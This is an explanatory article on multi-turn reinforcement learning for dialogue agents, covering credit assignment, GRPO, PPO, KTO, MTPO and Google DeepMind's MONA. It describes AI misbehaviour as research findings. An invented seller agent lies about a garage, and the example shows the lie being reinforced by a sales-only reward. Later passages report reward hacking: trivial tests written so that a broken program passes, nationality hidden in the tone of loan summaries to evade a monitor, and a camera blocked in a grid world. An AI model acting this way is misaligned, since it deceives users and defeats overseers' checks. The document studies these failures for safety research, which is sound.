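# Multi-turn reinforcement learning for dialogue agents: assigning credit to turns and choosing between task reward and safety penalty

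## A conversation as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Multi-turn reinforcement learning applies this to dialogue agents, which are programs that converse with a person to get something done. It trains them on whole conversations, often with a score given only at the end. The method suits customer service, tutoring, sales and negotiation, where a reply that looks fine by itself, such as an early offer of compensation, can harm the rest of the conversation.

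Designers then make two choices that shape what the agent learns. They decide how to divide the final score among the messages that led to it, a problem called credit assignment. They also decide what the score measures, which can be the task alone (such as a sale or a resolved complaint), safety alone (such as how far the agent misled its listener), or a mixture of the two.

### States, actions and replies

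The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, describe a customer-service agent at the Chinese delivery company Meituan in these terms. The state $s_t$ is the dialogue history, which consists of the agent's instructions and every message up to the user's latest. The action $a_t$ is the agent's whole next message. At Meituan, the action also includes some private reasoning and a business decision, such as whether to pay compensation. The transition comes from the user, whose reply is added to the history to form the next state. In this report, a turn means one complete message by the agent followed by the user's reply. The reward $r_t$ may be zero at every turn except the last. The agent is a policy $\pi_\theta(a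 \mid s)$, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next message, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights.

A language model writes a message one token, or short piece of text, at a time, so each token can also be treated as an action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, compares this view with treating each whole message as an action. At the token level, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the transition appends the next token. This fits a model solving a maths problem, where nobody interrupts until the answer is complete. At the turn level, someone else responds after every action, and the same message can draw different replies. The two views are compatible because the log-probability of a message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a training update that changes the probability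 of a message does so by changing the probabilities of its tokens. But credit must now be assigned both among turns and among the tokens within each turn.

Interactions vary widely in length. Zhang cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Conversations with people tend to be much shorter. *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) reports that a typical task-oriented spoken dialogue takes six or seven turns and rarely passes twenty.

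A conversation is a sequence of decisions because the agent's message changes what the user says next. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn language models, separate interactive settings from fixed transcripts, where the next user message stays the same whatever the model writes. A model trained on a fixed transcript can learn to produce a plausible fourth message, but it cannot find out that asking a question at turn 2 would have made that message unnecessary.

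### A house without a garage

In an invented example, a dialogue agent is selling a house, and a buyer asks it questions over four turns. Three facts matter to the buyer: the size, whether there is a garage, and the state of the roof. The buyer starts out 50% confident about each, and becomes 90% confident in whatever the agent says, true or false. At turn 1, the agent describes the size truthfully. At turn 2, the buyer asks about a garage, which the house doesn't have.

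| Seller's answer at turn 2 (invented) | Probability under the policy | Buyer's belief in a garage afterwards | Chance of a viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies: there is a garage | 0.2 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Evades the question | 0.4 | 50% | 0.6 |
| Admits there is none | 0.4 | 10% | 0.5 |

Turns 3 and 4 don't change any beliefs, so the buyer's belief about the roof stays at 50%. The reward is 1 for a viewing and 0 for anything else. The beliefs column doesn't affect the reward and is only useful for measuring how far the seller misled the buyer.

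The seller cannot see that column either. It has the text of the conversation, while the buyer's beliefs and goals stay hidden, which makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, review a generation of telephone systems that handled this explicitly. Such a system kept a probability distribution $b_t$ over hidden states (what the user wanted, what the user had really said as against what the speech recogniser heard, and the history so far) and updated it by Bayes' rule after every observation $o$:

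$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

A language-model agent usually keeps no such table. In Li and colleagues' formulation, it conditions directly on the history and any notes or documents it has retrieved, and any estimate it has of the user is implicit in how it continues the text.

Hidden state can also prevent correct credit assignment. Zhang gives a short proof, which can be illustrated with the invented house. Suppose a human seller can hear from the buyer's voice whether a garage matters, chooses between evading and admitting accordingly, and gets a viewing every time. The transcripts then show both answers, always followed by a viewing. They are equally consistent with evading raising the average chance of a viewing by one half or lowering it by one half, and more transcripts would not settle which is true. The proof requires actions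 that depend on information missing from the transcript, which a policy that reads only the transcript cannot use. An agent learning from its own fresh conversations should therefore still get the right answer by averaging over many of them. The problem is more serious for anyone who trains on logs of human staff.

### Value, advantage and the policy gradient

The return from turn $t$ is the total reward from there to the end, $G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less. Because dialogues are short, Su and colleagues note, designers normally set $\gamma$ to 0.99 or 1. With $\gamma = 1$ the return in the house example is simply 1 or 0, from whichever turn one starts counting. Three expectations build on it:

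$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The value $V$ is the expected return under the policy from this point in the conversation. $Q$ is the expected return once the agent has chosen a particular message. The advantage $A$ is how much better that message does than the policy's average. For the invented seller at turn 2, the value is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.60$. The lie has an advantage of $+0.2$, the evasion $0$, and the admission $-0.1$, so honesty does worse than the policy's average when only viewings count.

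Training raises the expected return $J(\theta)$ by following its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights increase it fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The formula amounts to sampling conversations and making each message more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It doesn't require a derivative of the user's behaviour, which is unavailable. Young and colleagues give the version with $Q$ in place of $A$. The two versions have the same expectation because $Q$ and $A$ differ only by a quantity that depends on the state, and such a quantity cancels out on average because a policy's probabilities sum to one. The version with $Q$ is noisier, however. All three answers about the garage have positive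 $Q$ values, so each update raises the probability of whichever answer was sampled, and it takes many samples for the differences in the size of these updates to separate the answers.

The sign of $A$ shows whether training raises or lowers the probability of each answer. If a softmax turned one adjustable score per kind of answer into probabilities, the expected gradient would be $0.2 \times 0.2 = +0.04$ for the lie's score, zero for the evasion's and $0.4 \times (-0.1) = -0.04$ for the admission's. Real training has to estimate these advantages from a limited number of conversations, and the main algorithms differ in how they estimate them and in how much they let a single update change the policy.

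### Four pieces of machinery

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several update steps on each batch of conversations, so it has to keep the new policy close to the one that produced the batch. It does this through the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\big],$$

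where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, the invented seller gains nothing more from a batch by raising the probability of the lie beyond 0.24, or by cutting that of the admission below 0.32. The estimate $\hat{A}_t$ usually relies on a critic, a second model that learns to predict value, and implementations for language models mostly apply both the ratio and the critic token by token. How good those predictions are remains, as Zhang notes, a matter of debate.

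Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does away with the critic, and with the memory a second large model takes up. The current policy generates several conversations, called rollouts, from the same start, and each rollout's advantage is its score relative to its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}.$$

In four invented rollouts with the house, the agent tells a lie that wins a viewing in the first, gives an evasive answer that doesn't in the second, and admits the truth in the last two, winning a viewing only in the third. The scores are 1, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are $+1$, $-1$, $+1$ and $-1$. Standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The lie and the lucky admission therefore both get $+1$, while the truthful sentence about the size, which opened all four conversations,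 gets $+1$ twice and $-1$ twice.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single examples labelled desirable or undesirable, without estimating advantages. It is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. For a message $a$ after history $s$, KTO computes $h = \log\big(\pi_\theta(a \mid s) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\big)$, which measures how much more likely the message is under the current policy than under a fixed reference model. It compares $h$ with a reference point $z$, an estimate of how far the policy has moved overall. Training then raises $\lambda_D\, \sigma(\beta(h - z))$ for desirable messages and $\lambda_U\, \sigma(\beta(z - h))$ for undesirable ones, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $\beta$ sets its steepness, and the two $\lambda$ weights correct for any imbalance between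 the labels. Because the curve flattens at both ends, no single example can change the policy very much. To use KTO on conversations, a designer has to turn scores into labels, for example by labelling every message in the better half of the rollouts desirable, which discards how much better those rollouts were.

The KL penalty penalises the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training maximises $J(\theta) - \beta D_{KL}$, with $D_{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)]$. The penalty helps to keep the language fluent and slows the exploitation of a flawed score. It penalises movement towards honesty as much as movement away from it, so it is not a safety device. For a single decision, the best policy under the penalty is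 $\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$. If the invented seller's starting probabilities serve as the reference, this policy lies 73% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 24% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and no value of $\beta$ brings the rate below the initial 20%.

### One round of training

Gao and colleagues combine most of these parts. They use language models to extract user profiles from anonymised service logs. Each profile describes how a customer communicates, how readily they disclose facts, how they behave in a dispute, how steady their temper is, and what they want. Another language model then plays the customer with one of these profiles in its prompt. The agent and simulated user take turns, and with each reply the simulated user outputs a satisfaction rating and a signal for whether the conversation is over. At the end, the last rating becomes the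 outcome reward, the single score for the conversation. The policy produces a group of rollouts, the algorithm compares their scores as in GRPO, and a clipped update with a KL penalty adjusts the weights. The adjusted policy then generates the next batch.

Unlike imitation, this training exposes the agent to the consequences of its own messages. Gao and colleagues argue that a model that copies human transcripts also copies the humans' premature concessions. In this design, one model both plays the customer and scores the agent. Others use a separate judge model for scoring, or a simple check such as whether a booking exists in a database. Either way, the drawback is that the agent learns what works on a simulation, and Young and colleagues warned in 2013 that policies readily exploit a simulated user's inconsistencies.

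### The same questions on the telephone

Young and colleagues credit two speech researchers, Levin and Pieraccini, with the idea, dating from about 1997, of treating dialogue management as a Markov decision process and learning the policy by reinforcement. In the fuller account, *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), the objective was meant to reflect several dimensions of a dialogue, chosen to suit the application. What to include in the score was therefore an open design question long before anyone trained a language model this way.

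*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011) describes NJFun, a telephone guide to leisure activities in New Jersey. NJFun used a simple score of $+1$ if the system queried its database with exactly the activity, place and time in the user's assignment and $-1$ otherwise, with no penalty for length. The designers reduced the dialogue history to 62 possible states. In 42 of them, the system had a choice of two actions, such as asking an open or a restrictive question, or confirming what it had heard or moving on. AT&T employees held 311 training dialogues with a version that chose between the actions at random. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another in these dialogues, then worked backwards from the final score to calculate a $Q$ value for every choice.

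NJFun had few states, and they recurred often enough to count, so it could assign credit to individual turns from a reward that came only at the end. The history of a free-form conversation with a language model almost never recurs, so the same counting method does not work there.

Task completion, which the system was trained to optimise, rose from 52% in training to 64% in 124 test dialogues, but the p-value of 0.059 was just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. On users' third to sixth tasks, completion rose from 46% to 69%. On their first two, it fell from 66% to 55%, a drop that may well be chance. Two closely related measures computed from the system's logs also improved. Users' ratings of how easy the system was and whether they would use it again showed no significant change.

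Later systems mostly added a price for time. In the common design that both Young and colleagues and Su and colleagues describe, the return is

$$20 \times \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - N,$$

where $N$ is the number of turns. This is already a task reward minus a weighted penalty, and the weight matters. A system that needs ten more turns does well to continue only if its chance of success is above one half; below that, hanging up on the caller scores higher. Some researchers took the weights from data instead, by a regression that predicts users' satisfaction from measurements of the dialogue. According to Young and colleagues, success and length usually turned out to be the most important predictors anyway.

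Success was hard to measure outside the laboratory because often only the user knows what they wanted. Even paid subjects with written assignments made mistakes. Su and colleagues show one who forgot to ask for a restaurant's phone number, so the subject's rating disagreed with the objective check. One remedy was to discard every such dialogue, but this wasted data and did not work with real callers. Su and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on simulated dialogues to predict success from the course of the conversation. It was an early relative of the judge models that now score language-model agents.

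## Credit for one turn at a time, or one score for the whole conversation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, mostly avoids credit assignment by training on one reply at a time. Raters compare two replies to the same history, and a reward model learns scores that account for their choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that a rater prefers reply $a$ to reply $a'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

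$$P(a \succ a' \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,a')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The policy then learns to write replies with high scores, usually under a KL penalty. As far as the algorithm is concerned, each conversation has one turn and nothing follows it.

Real dialogues have to be split up to fit this format. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) describes the common method, which treats everything up to the user's last message as fixed context and trains the policy only on the final reply. A developer can also collect comparisons at every turn and treat each turn as a separate problem. Both methods work with existing tools, and neither has to divide credit between turns because each score applies to exactly one message.

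### A question that pays off later

A score for a single reply has to account for everything that happens afterwards, and raters often can't judge that. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Answering directly is usually right, but here asking the user for details would be better. A rater who sees only the two candidate replies doesn't know what the user would say to the question, or how much that would improve the next answer.

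Suppose that in the invented house example, the seller can also ask at turn 2 what the buyer wants a garage for. The buyer only needs somewhere to keep bicycles, and the house has a dry cellar. When the seller mentions the cellar at turn 3, the chance of a viewing rises to 0.9. The question is then the best message available, better even than the lie, which gives a 0.8 chance. But a rater who scores each reply by how well it answers the buyer will probably rank the question near the bottom, because it doesn't answer anything. Training on those scores makes the seller ask the question less often, regardless of how many viewings it would have led to.

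The histories cause a separate problem, because someone else wrote the earlier turns in a logged conversation, while a deployed agent has to continue from its own. If the logs come from human sellers who never evaded a question, the agent has had no practice at turn 3 with a buyer annoyed by an evasion at turn 2. Gao, Zhan and colleagues call this covariate shift and compare it to a known weakness of imitation learning: low error on the training data is weak evidence of good performance once the learner's own mistakes determine what it sees next. They blame covariate shift for language models' failure to ask clarifying questions and to correct their own errors, though short-sighted scores could equally explain the failure to ask clarifying questions.

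The two problems need different solutions. Generating fresh histories with the current policy removes the mismatch, but would not by itself improve how the seller's question is scored. REFUEL, the method that Gao, Zhan and colleagues propose, generates fresh histories and also compares how conversations end.

### Short-sighted on purpose

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also propose training one step at a time as a safety measure in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a paper from Google DeepMind. They intend it to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In the multi-step kind, it can earn that reward only by combining two or more steps.

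Suppose the invented seller's reward comes from a calendar that counts confirmed viewings. At turn 2 the seller talks the buyer into a "no-obligation slot", and at turn 4 it marks the slot as confirmed, although the buyer never agreed to come. The first message is worth something only because of the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds such plans because the reward at turn 4 flows back to turn 2:

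$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\,V(s_{t+1}) \,\big].$$

MONA deletes the second term and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \,\big].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. In the calendar example, the message at turn 2 earns only the approval the overseer gives it. The overseer doesn't have to spot the trick, as long as a no-obligation slot doesn't seem especially useful to them.

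Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from each quantity to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something in its objective. Under ordinary training, the action at turn 2 leads through every later state to every later reward, all of which are in the objective. MONA leaves the later rewards out of the objective, so the path ends at the current step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a bad idea sound good. MONA removes the training pressure to set up a multi-step hack, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such hacks never occur, since an agent can still stumble on the first half of one if it happens to earn approval.

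### What happened in the tests

The experiments gave both methods the same reward at every step and changed only whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps. In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, whose score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that required sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent submitted a program that sorted the list. Across ten random seeds, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on held-out tests. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the prompt told the model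 to be a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

The second environment involved loan applications. The model first summarised an application, under a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct label every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could score at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ordinary agent beat that limit while rarely triggering the monitor's penalty. It described the finances of applicants of one nationality more negatively, then used that difference in tone to make its decisions. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. MONA's agent scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

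The ordinary agent did encode nationality in the tone of the summary, but the evidence that the monitor taught it to hide its reasoning this way is weak. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still used the hidden code. They suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training began.

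The third environment does not involve language. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original team's released data for a version trained with PPO. Ordinary training ended with cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always cheated, and it unlearned the cheating. This supports their explanation, because the agent had already found the hack and lost it only because training stopped rewarding it.

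MONA's near-perfect score in the grid depended on near-perfect approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that already did the task as intended. Heath replaced this with a learned overseer made of two classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best run in this small pilot showed no hacking but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Undertraining probably explains the low rate, since the agent had 1,536 training steps and the original had about a million. Because the overseer includes a classifier for hacking, the pilot also can't test MONA's most interesting claim, that the overseer does not need to recognise the hack.

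These environments support the mechanism, but none of them involves a conversation with a person, so they don't show how well an overseer could judge the twentieth message in a conversation about a complaint.

### As far ahead as the overseer

With MONA, the agent plans only as far ahead as its overseer does. The invented seller will learn to ask what the garage is for only if the overseer foresees that the answer might be bicycles. The agent also won't learn clever plans that nobody can understand, whether they are harmful or not. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" from AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of it.

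The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose an expert human seller could estimate, for each possible answer about the garage, how likely a viewing would be if she took over from there. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if her estimates are accurate, picking the answer with the highest estimate at every turn works at least as well as copying her. It usually works better, because people find it easier to compare options than to think of the best one unprompted. If the estimates instead assume that a perfect seller takes over, MONA finds the best possible policy.

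Letting the overseer see what happens next to improve its estimates brings the hacking back. In the loan environment, the researchers tried scoring each summary by passing it to a frozen copy of the model and checking the decision. The agent soon went back to encoding nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. This matters for dialogue, where an obvious way to judge a message is to play the conversation forward with a simulated user. Approval has to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, rather than on whether it worked in a rollout.

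MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one turn, such as the lie about the garage. An overseer who has the house's floor plan can reject the lie, but one who sees only the chat may well prefer the confident answer. Farquhar and colleagues classed sycophancy, where an agent tells users what they want to hear, as the same kind of failure. They thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025, and advised against using MONA on them.

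### The case for judging the whole

Lang and colleagues also start from the problem that a rater can't foresee what a reply will lead to, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that the rater should see the finished conversation. For example, a seller who opens with too high a price may look foolish at turn 1 but shrewd once the sale closes. A rater comparing individual replies would penalise the opening price before seeing its effect.

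The disagreement with MONA is about how much to trust the final judgement. Showing the judge the ending adds information if the judge can distinguish good conversations from bad ones, but if the ending can mislead the judge, training on its judgement rewards whatever misled it.

In Lang and colleagues' method, a preference model takes two finished conversations that started from the same point and outputs the probability that the first is better. Because the model doesn't have to score each conversation separately, it can represent circular preferences. For example, a rater might prefer a thorough lesson to a quick one, a lively lesson to a thorough one, and a quick lesson to a lively one. Bradley–Terry scores can't represent these preferences, because no three numbers can satisfy all three comparisons.

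Without a score there is no single return to maximise, so a policy can only be better or worse than another policy. Lang and colleagues look for the one that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, and because the game is symmetric, a policy in equilibrium has at least an even chance against any other. (The full version adds a KL penalty to both sides.) Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), approaches it by self-play. The policy holds two conversations from the same start, and the preference model compares them. At each point in the conversation, a message's $Q$ value is then the probability that the conversation it leads to will beat a fresh one by the same policy, less the KL penalty still to come. After round $k$ the policy becomes

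$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\beta\eta}\; \pi_k(a \mid s)^{1-\beta\eta}\; e^{\eta\, Q_k(s,a)},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. The exponential favours messages that lead to winning conversations, while the other two factors keep the policy near the reference model and near its previous version. Lang and colleagues prove that, with exact $Q$ values and a suitably shrinking $\eta$, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as $1/k$. The version for language models estimates the values with a critic and drops the term that ties the policy to its previous version.

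That critic outputs one value per turn, so MTPO does not give every turn equal credit. It uses feedback on the whole conversation but calculates separately how much to change each message. Evidence for MTPO therefore supports conversation-level feedback, but it is only weak evidence on whether turns should get equal credit.

### Teaching a student who won't say how they learn

The main test, Education Dialogue, pairs a teacher agent with a simulated student. The student learns best in a particular way, such as through discussion or hands-on activities, but the teacher doesn't know which at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the example conversations and chose between pairs of them to provide the training preferences. The agents had 770 million and 3 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

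For comparison, Lang and colleagues trained single-turn agents on pairs of replies, using a judge model told to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 conversations for each match-up. MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO that plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference model.

| Match-up | Win rate of the first, 770M model | Win rate of the first, 3B model |
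|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72% | 93–95% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

The first row is the fairest test of whole-conversation scoring, because both methods learn a Bradley–Terry reward and differ mainly in what the judge compares. Whole-conversation scoring has a small advantage with the smaller model and a large one with the bigger model. In a separate comparison with a weaker judge and three random seeds, multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Against the model from before reinforcement learning, however, multi-turn RLHF won 79% of the time and single-turn RLHF won 84%. Lang and colleagues say that all their multi-turn methods significantly outperform the single-turn ones. The evidence for this is convincing for MTPO but weaker for multi-turn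 RLHF.

They also tried a stronger single-turn baseline, which played the conversation out to the end from each candidate reply before comparing the two. It still lost to multi-turn RLHF, 59% to 41%. They argue that such comparisons depend on how the old policy would have continued the conversation, so they go out of date as training changes the policy.

It is harder to tell how much the teaching improved, because Gemini Ultra supplied both the training preferences and the final evaluations, and no human judged the lessons. A teacher that had learned to produce lessons Gemini preferred, without teaching any better, would score just as well. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the true target of their experiment is Gemini's preference. MONA's programming experiment, by contrast, had held-out tests that could expose such a gap between score and quality.

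In a second environment, a simulated car dealer tries to sell at the highest price, and the reward is the price. Ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward reached an average of 58.4. MTPO reached 57.1 when it learned only which of two conversations had gone better, and 58.6 with a preference model trained beforehand on such comparisons. RLHF on the same kind of data reached 53.2. Learning from comparisons of whole conversations can therefore come close to learning from the actual price, at least in a simple negotiation.

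### The same credit for every turn

GRPO gives every message in a conversation the same advantage. Of four new hypothetical conversations about the house, only the first two end in a viewing, so the advantages are again +1 for every message in those two and −1 for every message in the others.

| Invented conversation | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Return | Advantage given to every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
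| A | Lies about the garage | Offers no times | 1 | +1 |
| B | Admits there is none | Offers evening viewings | 1 | +1 |
| C | Evades the question | Offers evening viewings | 0 | −1 |
| D | Admits there is none | Offers evening viewings | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces the lie in A exactly as much as the useful offer of evening viewings in B, and it discourages that same offer in C and D. It also reinforces A's failure to offer any times. The group's four scores don't identify which message won or lost the viewing.

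Over many groups, most of this cancels out. With the original example's probabilities and the average return of 0.6 as the baseline, an admission at turn 2 gets $+0.4$ when it leads to a viewing and $-0.6$ when it doesn't. Each happens half the time, so the average is $-0.1$, which is the admission's true advantage. The other two answers also average out to their true advantages. For a return that is always 0 or 1, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the average update from a given start but not its direction. Equal credit is therefore noisy but correct on average. More precise credit would reinforce the lie more reliably, because the lie leads to more viewings.

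If all four conversations in a group succeed, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, even if two of the sellers lied and two told the truth. The same happens if all four fail. In either case, only the KL penalty still acts on the policy. With a success rate $p$ and groups of $n$, the probability that all succeed or all fail is $p^n + (1-p)^n$. At the invented seller's initial rate of 60%, this affects about 16% of groups of four. At 90% it affects about 66%, so more conversations are wasted as the agent improves.

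### Why longer conversations are noisier

The noise grows with the number of turns, and splitting the return into its sources shows why. With $T$ turns and a reward only at the end,

$$R - V(s_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, A(s_t,a_t) + U_t \,\big], \qquad U_t = V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t),$$

where $V(s_{T+1})$ stands for the final score $R$. $A$ is what the agent's choice of message contributed at each turn, and $U$ is how far the user's reply then turned out better or worse than expected. Each term averages zero given everything that came before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

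$$\text{Var}(R) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, \text{Var}(A_t) + \text{Var}(U_t) \,\big].$$

Under equal credit, the message at turn 2 gets the whole sum as its weight, though only one term is about that message. In the original house example, the return has a variance of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The choice of answer about the garage accounts for $0.2 \times 0.2^2 + 0.4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.012$ of that, or 5%. The other 95% comes from the buyer's reactions and the later turns. It takes about 200 conversations with each answer, or roughly 500 in all, for the difference between evading (0.6) and admitting (0.5) to be twice its standard error.

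If every turn adds about the same variance, the variance of each message's weight grows in proportion to $T$, while the message's own contribution stays the same size. An agent therefore needs about five times as many 20-turn conversations as 4-turn conversations to learn equally well from any single message. If the return is 0 or 1, its variance can't exceed 0.25, so each turn's contribution shrinks as conversations get longer, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls in the same way. Scoring each reply by itself avoids this problem because what happens at turn 19 can't affect the score for turn 2. But that score also leaves out any real effect of turn 2 on turn 19, unless the rater foresaw it.

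A critic removes part of the noise without giving up those effects. It compares the final score with the value at the current turn, $V(s_t)$, whereas GRPO compares it with an average from the start of the conversation. An accurate critic therefore cancels the noise from turns before $t$. If all turns are equally noisy, this roughly halves the variance, averaged over the turns of a long conversation. Late turns benefit most, and the opening message doesn't benefit because the whole conversation is still ahead of it.

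## A reward for every turn

A critic estimates a turn's value from how conversations tend to end. Some designers instead score each turn directly, as soon as it happens. The score can come from a fixed rule (such as a deduction for repeating a sentence), a judge model, or the user's next reply.

The main argument for rewarding every turn is that noise from later turns doesn't affect an immediate score. Turn-level rewards can also distinguish between conversations that ended the same way, so a group of rollouts that all succeeded or all failed can still produce useful updates.

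*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares three reward arrangements. The agent receives only an outcome reward, turn rewards and the outcome reward merged into one score at the end, or each turn reward at its own turn and the outcome reward at the end. Without discounting, a given conversation earns the same total under the merged and turn-by-turn arrangements, so the same policy is best under both. If one of them trains a better agent, the algorithm must learn better from it. Comparing either with the outcome reward alone is harder to interpret, because adding turn rewards also changes the goal.

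### Rules for using a search engine

Wei and colleagues' agents answer factual questions using a search engine, so a program rather than a person responds to them. In the first test, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, searches Wikipedia at turn 1 and answers at turn 2. It receives small rule-based rewards for a working search call and for search results that contain the answer. It receives a reward of 1 if its own answer exactly matches the correct one.

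Standard GRPO has no way to use a reward for a single turn. The modified version, MT-GRPO, samples a group of messages from the same point in the conversation and compares their turn rewards, just as GRPO compares final scores. It then adds up the advantages from the current turn onward:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \alpha^{k-t}\, \hat A^{\text{turn}}_{i,k} + \alpha^{T-t}\, \hat A^{\text{outcome}}_i,$$

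where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later results count. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and a good search, with a turn advantage of $+1$, precedes a wrong answer, with an outcome advantage of $-1$. The search gets $1 - 1 = 0$ and the answer gets $-1$. GRPO with only an outcome reward would discourage both.

MT-GRPO answered 50.1% of validation questions correctly, compared with 33.5% for GRPO with merged rewards. GRPO with only the outcome reward scored 0% and ended up making no working search calls. The untrained model scored 4.7%, so outcome-only training evidently broke down and is a weak baseline. The comparison with merged rewards is fairer, but MT-GRPO also normalises the turn and outcome rewards separately, so the two methods differ in more than timing.

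MT-GRPO needs $n^{T-1}$ conversations from each start, where $n$ is the group size and $T$ is the number of turns. This grows exponentially with the number of turns, and groups of eight with four turns already need 512 conversations. Every conversation in a group must also have the same number of turns, but conversations with people vary in length.

### A judge with the answer key

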